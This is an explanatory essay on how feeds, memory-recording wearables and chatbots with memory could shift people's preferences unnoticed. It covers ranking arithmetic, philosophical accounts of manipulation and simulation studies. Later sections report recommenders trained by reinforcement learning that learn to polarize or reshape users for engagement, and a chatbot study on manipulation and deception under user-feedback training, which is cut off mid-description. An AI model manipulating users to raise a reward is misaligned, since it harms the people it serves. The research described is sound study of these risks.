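# How AI systems could gradually influence people without being noticed: feeds, assistants and memory devices

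## The systems involved and the argument in five steps

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Recommender systems run the main feeds of most large social media platforms. Memory-augmenting devices, a newer class of product, record parts of a person's life and later search, summarise or resurface them. Chatbots that keep notes on their users between conversations do something similar. Because these systems influence much of what people read, watch or recall, some people argue that they could shift beliefs, tastes and habits so slowly that neither the people affected nor anyone studying them would notice. The argument has several parts, and people often cite evidence about one part as if it settled the others.

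### How a recommender system works

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), written by LinkedIn engineers, gives an unusually complete description of the company's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members. Software first gathers candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then estimates how likely the member is to like each post, comment on it, share it, or linger on it past a set time. The software multiplies these estimates by weights, adds them up for each post, and orders the posts by their totals. Some business rules then make final changes. Whatever the member does in the feed becomes training data for the model, which LinkedIn updates every day.

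Feeds filter out most posts before the ranking model runs. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) describes a step at LinkedIn that sends only a few hundred posts to later stages, so a post dropped at this step isn't considered again.

X published the weights of its own feed in August 2026, which lets outsiders follow the arithmetic. The Russian-language report by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 0.4 for opening a post, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and minus 234 for reporting the post to moderators. Each weight multiplies the estimated probability that this particular viewer will take that action. (People who missed this worked out that one report cancels 468 likes. It doesn't: reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes, and the large weight is there so that they register at all.)

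Suppose a user called Ines opens the app, and either a photo from a museum she follows or a stranger's angry thread about bus lanes could appear at the top of her feed. The example below uses X's weights with invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: score | Thread: probability | Thread: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Open the post | 0.4 | 10% | 0.040 | 20% | 0.080 |
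| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.128 | | 0.227 |

The thread scores higher, although Ines is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it. This lowers the thread's score to 0.170, which is still ahead. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the released code, the real calculation has about sixty terms and several further adjustments.

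Ines clicks on the thread and reads it. X uses recent activity in its next search for candidates, so similar posts become more likely to enter the pool. On LinkedIn, a click like hers would also affect the model's training data. The engineers keep every post that a member saw and clicked, but only a random tenth of those the member saw and ignored. The next daily update adjusts the model to the new data. The click also stays in the member's stored history, which holds up to 1,000 posts with the member's reactions to them.

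Her click also affects what strangers see, because the system estimates one person's response from how similar people responded to similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and feeds, calls this kind of prediction actuarial.

Ines can only click on what the ranking shows her, so the record of her interests is partly a record of earlier rankings. If she reads more about bus lanes over the following months, nobody can tell from the log alone whether she already had that interest or the feed helped to create it.

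### Devices and assistants that remember

Memory-augmenting devices may record, transcribe, summarise, search or remind. Marketplace's *What it's like to have an AI wearable record everything you say* (2025) followed Karynn Ikeda and Philipp Comans, a couple near Sacramento who switched on their Limitless pendants after work. An app kept the recordings and transcripts, answered questions about them, and turned one day's conversation into a list of priorities for the next, which included a quotation from Ikeda about tidying up before bed. The app often confused the two speakers and was poor at recognising sarcasm.

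Errors of that sort are easy to spot, but a device's interpretations are harder to check. The CNN reporter Eadicicco (2026), in *AI devices that see, listen and record*, wore a Bee, a wristband that listens to conversation, to a board game night and mentioned an upcoming move. The Bee app later offered a useful reminder to book movers. It also described Eadicicco as anxious about "stability", which Eadicicco had not felt, and suggested photographing a favourite corner of the old flat. Amazon, which owns Bee, replied that such insights can be less precise early on, when the device has little context.

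Bee deletes the audio after transcribing it, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*. This protects privacy, but it leaves the wearer with no recording to check the text against, which matters if people come to remember the summary instead of the event.

A chatbot with persistent memory also builds an account of its user, but without a microphone running all day. Meta launched an assistant called Muse in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *Meta's AI agent on a keychain*, it remembers a user's preferences between sessions and can connect to email, calendar, health and shopping apps. In both cases, the software writes most of the account itself and draws on it in what it later tells the person.

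Amazon has already connected such a device, Bee, to a recommender system. TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go* reports that, with a paid Bee subscription, things people mention in recorded conversations can appear as product recommendations on Amazon's home page.

### What is on sale and what is rumour

Amazon bought Bee in 2025 and since October 2026 has sold two new models, the $74.99 Frontier wristband and the $99.99 Eclipse, a card that sticks to the back of a phone. Friend, a start-up, sells a $249 pendant that talks to its wearer. It keeps its memory of conversations for only about 30 days unless the owner pays $10 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (2026). Plaud makes clip-on recorders aimed mostly at meetings. Meta sells millions of smart glasses with cameras and microphones, and in December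 it began selling the $299 Muse Charm, a keychain gadget for talking to Muse, in the United States. Meta states in *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) that the Charm's cameras take a picture only on request, which makes it closer to a chatbot with a memory than to an all-day recorder. By contrast, the Looki L1, which Storyboard18 covered at a trade show in January 2026, films the wearer's point of view continuously and condenses the day into a comic strip. In 2025 Microsoft released Recall, a feature on some Windows computers that takes regular snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable.

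Apple is testing two features for its newest watches. One writes summaries of conversations, and the other shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. According to Engadget's *Apple's latest watchOS 27 beta enables Siri Recap and Live Rewind*, Apple says neither feature stores audio.

In late 2025, Meta bought Limitless and discontinued the pendant that Ikeda and Comans wore, though it still supports existing owners, according to Happy Mag's *Meta's rumoured AI pendant wants to remember every conversation you have*.

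Other devices are still only rumoured. Mint's *Meta is building a new AI pendant designed to record and transcribe* relays a report by The Information about an internal memo, in which Meta plans to start testing a recording pendant in 2027, possibly built on Limitless technology. Meta had not announced any such product when Techlusive (2026) covered the story in June. According to other reports, Meta is testing glasses that sense their surroundings all the time (Sarwar (2026) summarises these reports in *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses*), OpenAI is building a screenless speaker meant as a companion, and Apple is exploring a pendant with a camera. These reports suggest what companies want to build, but not how many people use such devices now. Companies have also misjudged demand before. Humane's $699 AI Pin, a much-publicised wearable of 2024, lasted about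 a year.

### How experiments measure influence

Suppose a survey finds that people who spend hours on a feed are angrier at their political opponents than people who don't. The feed may have made them angry, or angry people may enjoy the feed. A randomised experiment separates the two possibilities by using a coin toss to assign each person in a large group to one of two versions of the feed. The two sets of people will start out alike on average, in temperament, politics and everything else, so any later difference too big to be luck must come from the feed.

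The comparison group is used to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the influence. Nobody ever observes the counterfactual for an individual. An experiment can therefore measure a feed's average effect on a thousand people without showing which of them it affected, or whether some changed in the opposite direction.

Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. Hertel and colleagues report that when LinkedIn compared its new ranking model with the old one, members with the new model spent 2.10% more time on the feed and liked, commented or reshared 3.52% more. So changing the ranking changes behaviour. The test doesn't show whether it changed what anyone wanted, since better predictions of unchanged tastes would produce the same figures. It also doesn't show how the feed affects people compared with having no feed, because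 it only compared one ranking model with another.

Those LinkedIn figures are relative changes. Studies of opinion more often use percentage points, which are differences between percentages. If support for a policy is 40% in one group and 43% in the other, the effect is 3 percentage points, or a relative rise of 7.5%. For outcomes on a scale, researchers tend to use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. If people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. An effect this small hardly matters for one person, but it may matter across a whole electorate.

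Small effects also require large studies to detect. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each group at 16 divided by the square of the effect in SD. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD therefore takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 SD takes about 40,000. A study of 500 people that finds "no effect" has ruled out large effects but provides very little evidence about tiny ones.

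### The five premises

The argument that AI systems could change people slowly and unnoticed needs all of the following.

1. Some systems have a reason to change their users, either because training has led them to it or because an owner has set it as a goal.
2. They are able to do so.
3. The small effects persist or add up.
4. The person affected does not notice.
5. Outsiders do not measure the change.

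"Reason" in the first premise means that a change in the user would raise the number that training maximises or earn the owner money, without implying that software wants anything. The owner's reasons are easier to document. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, points out that platforms forecast users' reactions but must use judgment to decide how much each reaction should count. X has publicly made such judgments. For original posts between people who follow each other, it raised the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20, which favours conversation among acquaintances. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to make a profit from a small fee on transactions, as IBTimes Australia's *Mark Zuckerberg Unveils Meta's Muse Charm Keychain at Connect* reports, so Meta would earn more if Muse's users bought more through it. None of this is evidence that either company has set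 out to change anyone's tastes. Whether a system might learn to do so in training, without anyone intending it, depends on technical details of how engineers define its reward.

Outside measurement is difficult when companies release only part of their code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the recommender code that X released in 2025 from the finished timeline back to its inputs, and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's August 2026 release is much fuller and includes the ranking weights, but X still withholds the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict rule violations, according to *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari). Even complete code would show only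 how X chooses posts. Measuring how the posts affect people takes experiments or long-running surveys.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A ranking model may get better results by serving people's existing tastes than by changing them. Even if changing them would work better, the model may be too weak to do it, or the effect may fade after a week. Ines may notice that the feed is full of posts about bus lanes and keep reading. Researchers may run the right study and find the shift. If people notice the influence or researchers measure it, it is still real but no longer hidden. Even if no system would get better results by changing people, they could still change as a side effect of what their feeds select.

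The argument is fragile because it depends on five uncertain steps. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They aren't independent, however. Large effects would be good evidence that the systems can change people, but would be hard for users and researchers to miss. Effects too small to notice avoid that problem, but the argument then depends almost entirely on their adding up over years. This last version is the one worth taking seriously, and it concludes only that such influence could happen. Whether it is happening and whether it counts as manipulation are separate questions.

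It is also too easy to treat missing evidence as support for this argument. If nobody has detected a change, that is equally consistent with a change that escapes detection and with no change at all.

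## What counts as manipulation, and whether it must be hidden

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives that a person can weigh, and coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. A feed that gradually changes a person's tastes does neither. Dressing up for a job interview, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), also does neither, yet few people would call it manipulation. Manipulation must therefore have some further distinguishing feature, and philosophers disagree about whether that feature is secrecy.

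### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it defeats the assumptions people normally rely on to work out why something is in front of them. The hiding has to be intentional. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness such as a bias, a bad mood or a lack of information, and targeting one person's particular weaknesses makes things worse, but strictly speaking only the hiddenness is essential. (In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three put exploiting weaknesses into the definition itself.)

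Susser and colleagues' main example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, friends who want company openly parade martinis in front of this person, who gives in. In another, friends who want the person to stay sober post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know the person will see them. Susser and colleagues count only the articles as manipulation, even though the articles lead to the better decision. In the first version the person knew about the temptation and could take it into account, whereas in the second the person acted on someone else's plan without knowing there was one.

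The law professor Cass Sunstein objected that it is hard to say exactly what must be hidden, since nobody understands every cause of their own choices. Susser and colleagues answer with the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can see that a health authority wants them to quit without knowing the psychology of disgust. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden, because the smokers' reasonable guess about its purpose would be wrong.

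Manipulation that the victim sees through is a harder problem. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several imagined cases. A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. An employee drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic who is up for the same promotion, openly hoping for a relapse. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to make her angry and believes that the algorithm favours such posts, but she still comes away resentful.

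Susser and colleagues reply to cases like the guilt trip that the victim either couldn't resist, and so was coerced, or could resist and simply acted on bad reasons. Marianne seems to fit neither description. She can close the app, so nobody is coercing her, and it would be odd to say she accepted a bad reason for a resentment she doesn't want.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's trick isn't manipulation if the buyer spots it. Whether the salesman manipulated the buyer would then depend on how alert the buyer was. Susser and colleagues can partly avoid this problem because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. Under this distinction, the salesman has still engaged in a manipulative practice even if the buyer spots the trick.

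### Faulty states of mind and indifference to reasons

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous even though his wife is faithful. Describing starving children vividly to make a listener care as much as the suffering deserves also appeals to emotion, but it isn't manipulation.

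Noggle's definition uses the influencer's own ideal of what the other person should believe, want or feel. Noggle chose this standard to match lying, since a liar asserts what they themselves disbelieve. An awkward result is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating people. Noggle accepts this and adds that the racist may be doing something worse. The martini drinker's friends are another awkward case, since their secret plan improves the decision. A ranking model has no opinion about how its users ought to feel, so the definition can apply only to the people responsible for the model.

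Nagging and peer pressure are also difficult for Noggle's account, because they don't obviously give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. Noggle has since widened the account in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). The wider account defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, and counts giving in against one's better judgment as one kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Noggle also wrote, leaves open whether pressure works by making people give in this way.

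Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On this account, people manipulate if they want someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Even someone who has the person's interests at heart can manipulate them. A meditation app may be good for its users, but its reminders are manipulative if the designers send them to increase use of the app and would have done so even if the reminders gave nobody a reason to meditate. (Klenk's paper appears to swap the yes and the no when it states this test, so the version here follows its definition.) Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but later called it indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones.

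This account covers much more than the guilt trip and Marianne's feed. Parents of small children often choose a method because it works, and so do most people who sell things. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as morally neutral. That is consistent, but it means that calling a feed manipulative in Klenk's sense is not in itself a criticism.

### Nudges, deception and drift

A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, changes how options appear in a way that predictably alters behaviour, without forbidding anything or changing costs much. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. They think most well-known nudges don't fit this description.

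Posts on a platform have to appear in some order, but this doesn't justify choosing an order that exploits people. Defenders of nudging often argue that some arrangement is unavoidable, and platforms could say the same. In reply to the argument about nudging, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

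Deception means causing someone to hold false beliefs, and Susser and colleagues treat it as one form of manipulation. People can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who mentions real plane crashes to keep another person off a flight. A feed could likewise distort a user's picture of the world even if every story it shows is accurate.

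Undirected drift is change that nobody intended and no process selected for, such as a listener losing interest in rock because a favourite band broke up. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* considers only non-accidental influence, so it excludes such cases. The distinction is harder to draw for trained systems, because if training keeps whatever raises a metric, an effect on users can be unintended without being an accident.

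### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition for AI systems. They describe four axes on which definitions differ.

An incentive here means the "reason" in the argument's first premise, limited to the reward a system receives in training. On a diagram of causes and effects, it appears as a path from the system's outputs, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. If angry people reply more and replies count towards the reward, there is a path through anger. Simulations have found similar paths in simple recommenders. A system may still never exploit such a path, because it has too little data, training or ability. A language model can also pick up manipulative behaviour without an incentive, from the text it learns to imitate.

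Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a trained system. Carroll and colleagues take it to mean that a system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Having intent in this sense doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. Under one formal definition, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and, according to its own model of the world, none would have served its goals better. But many trained systems have no explicit world model or list of goals to inspect. A ranking model like LinkedIn's turns a member's history into probabilities, without necessarily representing that a post will make her angry. Even a system that does plan might not model people in terms of beliefs and preferences, as humans do, so its planning might not look like an attempt to change anyone's mind even if it had that result.

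Defining manipulation without intent also causes problems. Some systems try out actions during training, and one of these could happen to be covert, harmful and good for the reward. It seems wrong to call a single accident of this kind manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest a test of behaviour that doesn't require finding a plan inside the system. Researchers would change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts to keep its influence over the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option, which is that an algorithm might count as manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation, even if they never wanted any.

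Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it just by asking people. Those asked may misunderstand the system, and some will agree that it changed them simply because an interviewer raised the possibility.

Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so judging it requires an estimate of what would otherwise have happened and a view about what is good for people. Some researchers avoid that judgment by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. By that standard, software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would count as manipulation.

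### Three things a person can fail to notice

"Unnoticed" can mean that a person doesn't notice the exposure, the influence or the change in themselves. Ines, the imaginary X user who clicked on a thread about bus lanes, can illustrate all three.

The exposure is Ines's contact with the posts about bus lanes. She sees each one, but she may not notice that they have gone from one in fifty of the posts in her feed to one in ten, and she can't see what the ranking left out. The influence is the posts' effect on her. She may know that her feed is full of them but believe that they don't affect her, or that nobody has any reason to put them there. The change is how Ines differs from a year ago. She has missed it if she thinks she has always cared this much about bus lanes.

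People can notice one of these and miss another, though Marianne notices all three. Someone who gives up meat after months of watching cooking videos notices the change, but may attribute it entirely to their own thinking.

Susser and colleagues are mainly concerned with hidden influence, including influence whose purpose is hidden. But slow influence could go unnoticed even if nobody hides anything. A platform could publish exactly how it ranks posts and why, and its users could still change too gradually to notice.

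### Four test cases

The verdicts below are inferences from the three definitions.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A music service broadens a listener's taste | No, if its purpose is what it seems | No, if the designers think the new taste is worth having | Depends on why the designers chose the method |
| A feed makes a user angrier, though nobody chose that | No | No | Only as regards keeping the user there |
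| An owner secretly tilts a feed towards a political party | Yes, if it works | Depends on whether the owner is sincere | Yes, unless the owner chose the method to give users reasons |
| An owner announces the tilt, and it still works | No | Depends on whether the owner is sincere | Yes, with the same exception |

Suppose the music service adds West African guitar music to Omar's playlists and, after a year, he loves it. If the company promotes those tracks because it pays lower royalties on them, the influence is hidden even though Omar knows that the service suggests songs, because his reasonable guess about its purpose is wrong. Klenk's test for manipulation is whether the designers wanted Omar to hear what is good about the music or only wanted him to keep listening.

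The angry feed doesn't fit definitions that require someone to intend the effect. Klenk's account covers part of the case. The owner wants the user to stay and reply, and chose the ranking without caring whether it gave the user any reason to. That makes the ranking manipulative as a way of keeping the user there, but the account doesn't cover the anger, because nobody was aiming at it. Carroll and colleagues' axes allow a fuller description, since the case could involve an incentive, covertness and harm without intent.

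The secret tilt looks like clear manipulation, but it wouldn't count under Noggle's definition if the owner sincerely believes that the party deserves more support, because the owner isn't trying to give anyone a faulty belief. A deliberate attempt to make users think the feed was neutral would still count. Excluding the tilt is a serious weakness in the definition when the subject is politics, because the owners most tempted to tilt a feed may be those with the strongest convictions.

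If the owner announces the tilt, it no longer counts as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, even if it shifts opinions just as far. The announcement matters because users can then leave or adjust for the tilt. But users who adjust too little still end up with opinions the owner chose for them, and a definition that requires manipulation to be hidden doesn't cover these cases.

Researchers can study these influences without first agreeing on what "manipulation" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's advice to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. With feeds, assistants and memory devices, the complaint may be about secrecy, harm, or the system owner's disregard for users' reasons, and each needs different evidence.

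### Which changes are illegitimate?

People's preferences change as they grow older, move house, fall ill and make friends, whether or not anyone tries to change them. If every significant change counted as manipulation, keeping readers informed through a news feed would count too, as Carroll and colleagues note. A complaint about influence therefore needs a baseline, a standard for how the person would or should have changed.

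One possible baseline is how a user's preferences would have changed without the system. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes earlier work in which Carroll and other researchers penalised a recommender for moving users' preferences away from this natural path. They estimated the path by working out how preferences would shift if users saw random recommendations. But "without the system" could also mean posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. Ines's interest in bus lanes might seem to come from the app if the baseline is no feed, but seem ordinary if the baseline is a local newspaper.

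The natural path may not be good, either. If people would have become more polarized on their own, a feed that calmed them down would count as interfering. Ashton and Franklin also object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. Omar is glad about the guitar music, which he wouldn't have found without the service.

Ashton and Franklin propose looking at meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also care about how their preferences change, and may be happy to acquire a taste through their own efforts but not through an app's. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people about the likely effect of a recommendation and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Carroll and colleagues suggest a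 simpler method, in which Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account.

This works well for Omar if he had wanted to broaden his taste. It also explains what is wrong with the angry feed if the user would prefer to be calmer. But people have no such wishes about many of their tastes, and Ines has probably never asked herself whether she wants to care about bus lanes. Some wishes don't deserve support, such as a wish to hate a minority more. Platforms also have a conflict of interest when users wish to spend less time on them.

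The system might also change the meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences: passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat without changing their wish to be healthy. But stability from one meal to the next does little to protect meta-preferences from an influence that lasts for years.

Carroll and colleagues also raise the idea of asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But the influence may have produced the approval. A user whose feed has made them angrier at politicians may well think the anger is justified and be glad of the change. Such approval isn't always worthless, since a good music teacher gives students both a taste for music and gratitude for having acquired it. Still, approval alone can't distinguish education from indoctrination. Regret can't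 either, because a later influence may have produced it.

Approval counts for more if people give it after learning how the change came about. The reader who stayed sober because of the articles on alcohol might be pleased with the result but still feel manipulated after learning why the friends had posted them. Approval also counts for more if it matches wishes the person recorded before the influence began. Researchers could ask people how they hope to change, randomly assign them to different feeds, and later compare how they changed with what they had hoped for. It is too late to do this for many users, such as those who joined a platform at 13 and have no adult wishes from before the feed.

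## Why a recommender might learn to change its users

The argument's first premise requires that a trained system has an incentive to change its users. Whether it does depends largely on the period over which training counts rewards. Training that counts only the next click gives no credit for a change in the user that leads to more clicks a month later, while training that counts all clicks over several months may reward that change heavily.

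### The next click and the sum of clicks

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which divides an interaction into steps. At each step the world is in some state, the software takes an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. For a feed, the action is a recommendation and the reward is engagement, such as a click. The state includes the user's preferences, which can change in response to what the feed shows.

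The software can't see preferences directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records look identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The software can still affect such preferences without observing them, just by learning which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

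Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be the rewards at successive steps, counting from the current one. Short-horizon training maximises only r₁. Long-horizon optimisation maximises the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less each later reward counts. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, is the standard way to maximise such a sum.

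Suppose a feed can show Ines either varied or provocative content. Varied content gets 0.50 clicks a session and doesn't change her. Provocative content gets 0.40 at first, but she gradually comes to like it more, so its click rate rises by 0.02 each session until it reaches 0.80.

| Session | Provocative: clicks this session | Varied: total so far | Provocative: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
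| 6 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 10.50 | 12.60 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 25.00 | 35.80 |

Varied content gets more clicks from Ines in the first session, but provocative content catches up in total clicks after 11 sessions and is 10.8 clicks ahead after 50. Before it catches up, it is never more than 0.30 clicks behind. Nobody has to intend to change Ines for this to happen. Engineers ask for more clicks over 50 sessions, and the sequence of content that gets the most is one that changes her.

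With no end date, provocative content wins only if γ is above about 0.84, meaning that a click in the next session counts for more than about 84% of a click in this one. The change in Ines's interest also has to last. If a fifth of her extra interest faded between sessions, her click rate for provocative content would never pass 0.50, and varied content would win at every horizon. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) gives a reason to expect some fading. Researchers often assumed in earlier models that people consume everything a feed recommends. If people can cut back instead, and if their opinions tend to return to a baseline, as in some psychological models, then cutting back should let them recover their original preferences.

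Short-horizon training can also leave Ines with a feed full of provocation. If the feed happens to show her six provocative sessions, a seventh would earn 0.52 clicks, which makes provocative content the better choice even if only the next click counts. But short-horizon training doesn't reward the software for going through the six low-click sessions first.

### What simulated recommenders learned

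The clearest evidence that software can learn to change users' preferences for a later benefit comes from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans coined the term "user tampering" for this. They say a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced had recommendations not affected users' later preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. One of the five simulated users was strongly left-wing and at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed left-wing and right-wing users to become keener on their own side when shown articles from the opposing side. They then trained the recommender with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

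With a left-wing user, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The rule gave it no way to change the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked.

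However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that this strategy did only about as well as a crude one that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source. They find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the polarizing strategy even though it had little advantage over a harmless one. The result also suggests that a platform in this position could forbid the polarizing strategy and lose very little.

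In a simulation from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a recommender could get more engagement by changing its users' tastes. Tastes were directions on a circle, like compass bearings. Users started out near 130 degrees and drifted towards tastes that the content they expected to see would satisfy. Engagement could be higher in some parts of the circle because users chose less randomly there. Over many interactions, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users away from their original tastes and bunched them together in one region. A short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less far.

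Engagement can't reveal whether such a shift is a problem, because a user whose tastes the system has completely changed may still be very engaged. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the shift with "safe shifts", which are changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. They used two safe shifts, no change at all and the natural path under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin criticised the second. The measure estimates how much a user would have valued the items they chose if they had held the safe preferences instead. A big drop in value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm.

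| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its users ended up choosing items that had negative value for them by either safe standard. Training that also rewarded value by the two safe standards largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%. The system trained this way therefore earned less engagement than the short-horizon one, so a company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to use it.

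Real platforms can't look up their users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Scores based on the inferred preferences were less accurate, but the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one.

In both simulations, the researchers built in the opportunity to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that their recommender exploited, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. These results make it hard to deny that software could learn such a strategy, but experiments on real users are needed to find out whether their tastes can be shifted with as much benefit to the recommender.

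### Short horizons are not a complete cure

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically whether keeping horizons short would solve this problem. In its main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points at first because Bob hates the idea, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, it gains 100 points for each further exposure. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting him.

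They prove a more general result for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences, where a person who moves to the second set cannot return to the first. If the second set allows a higher average reward than anything available under the first, changing the person is always optimal over a long enough horizon. Ines's example meets this condition because 0.80 is more than 0.50.

But a longer horizon can also remove the incentive to recommend clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust the feed less later. A system that counts only today's clicks will recommend clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon will also count the resulting loss of engagement. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Whether a longer horizon makes a feed better or worse for its users therefore depends on whether the long-run effects that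 harm them also reduce engagement.

The 2024 paper also compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and finds a flaw in each. Serving people's final preferences rewards any influence they end up approving of. Serving their initial preferences can lock them in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will work to keep him one. A stricter rule allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the action to doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out every action.

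Chatbots can develop a related problem even when trained to optimize over a very short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations, scored them as a user might with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on the scores.

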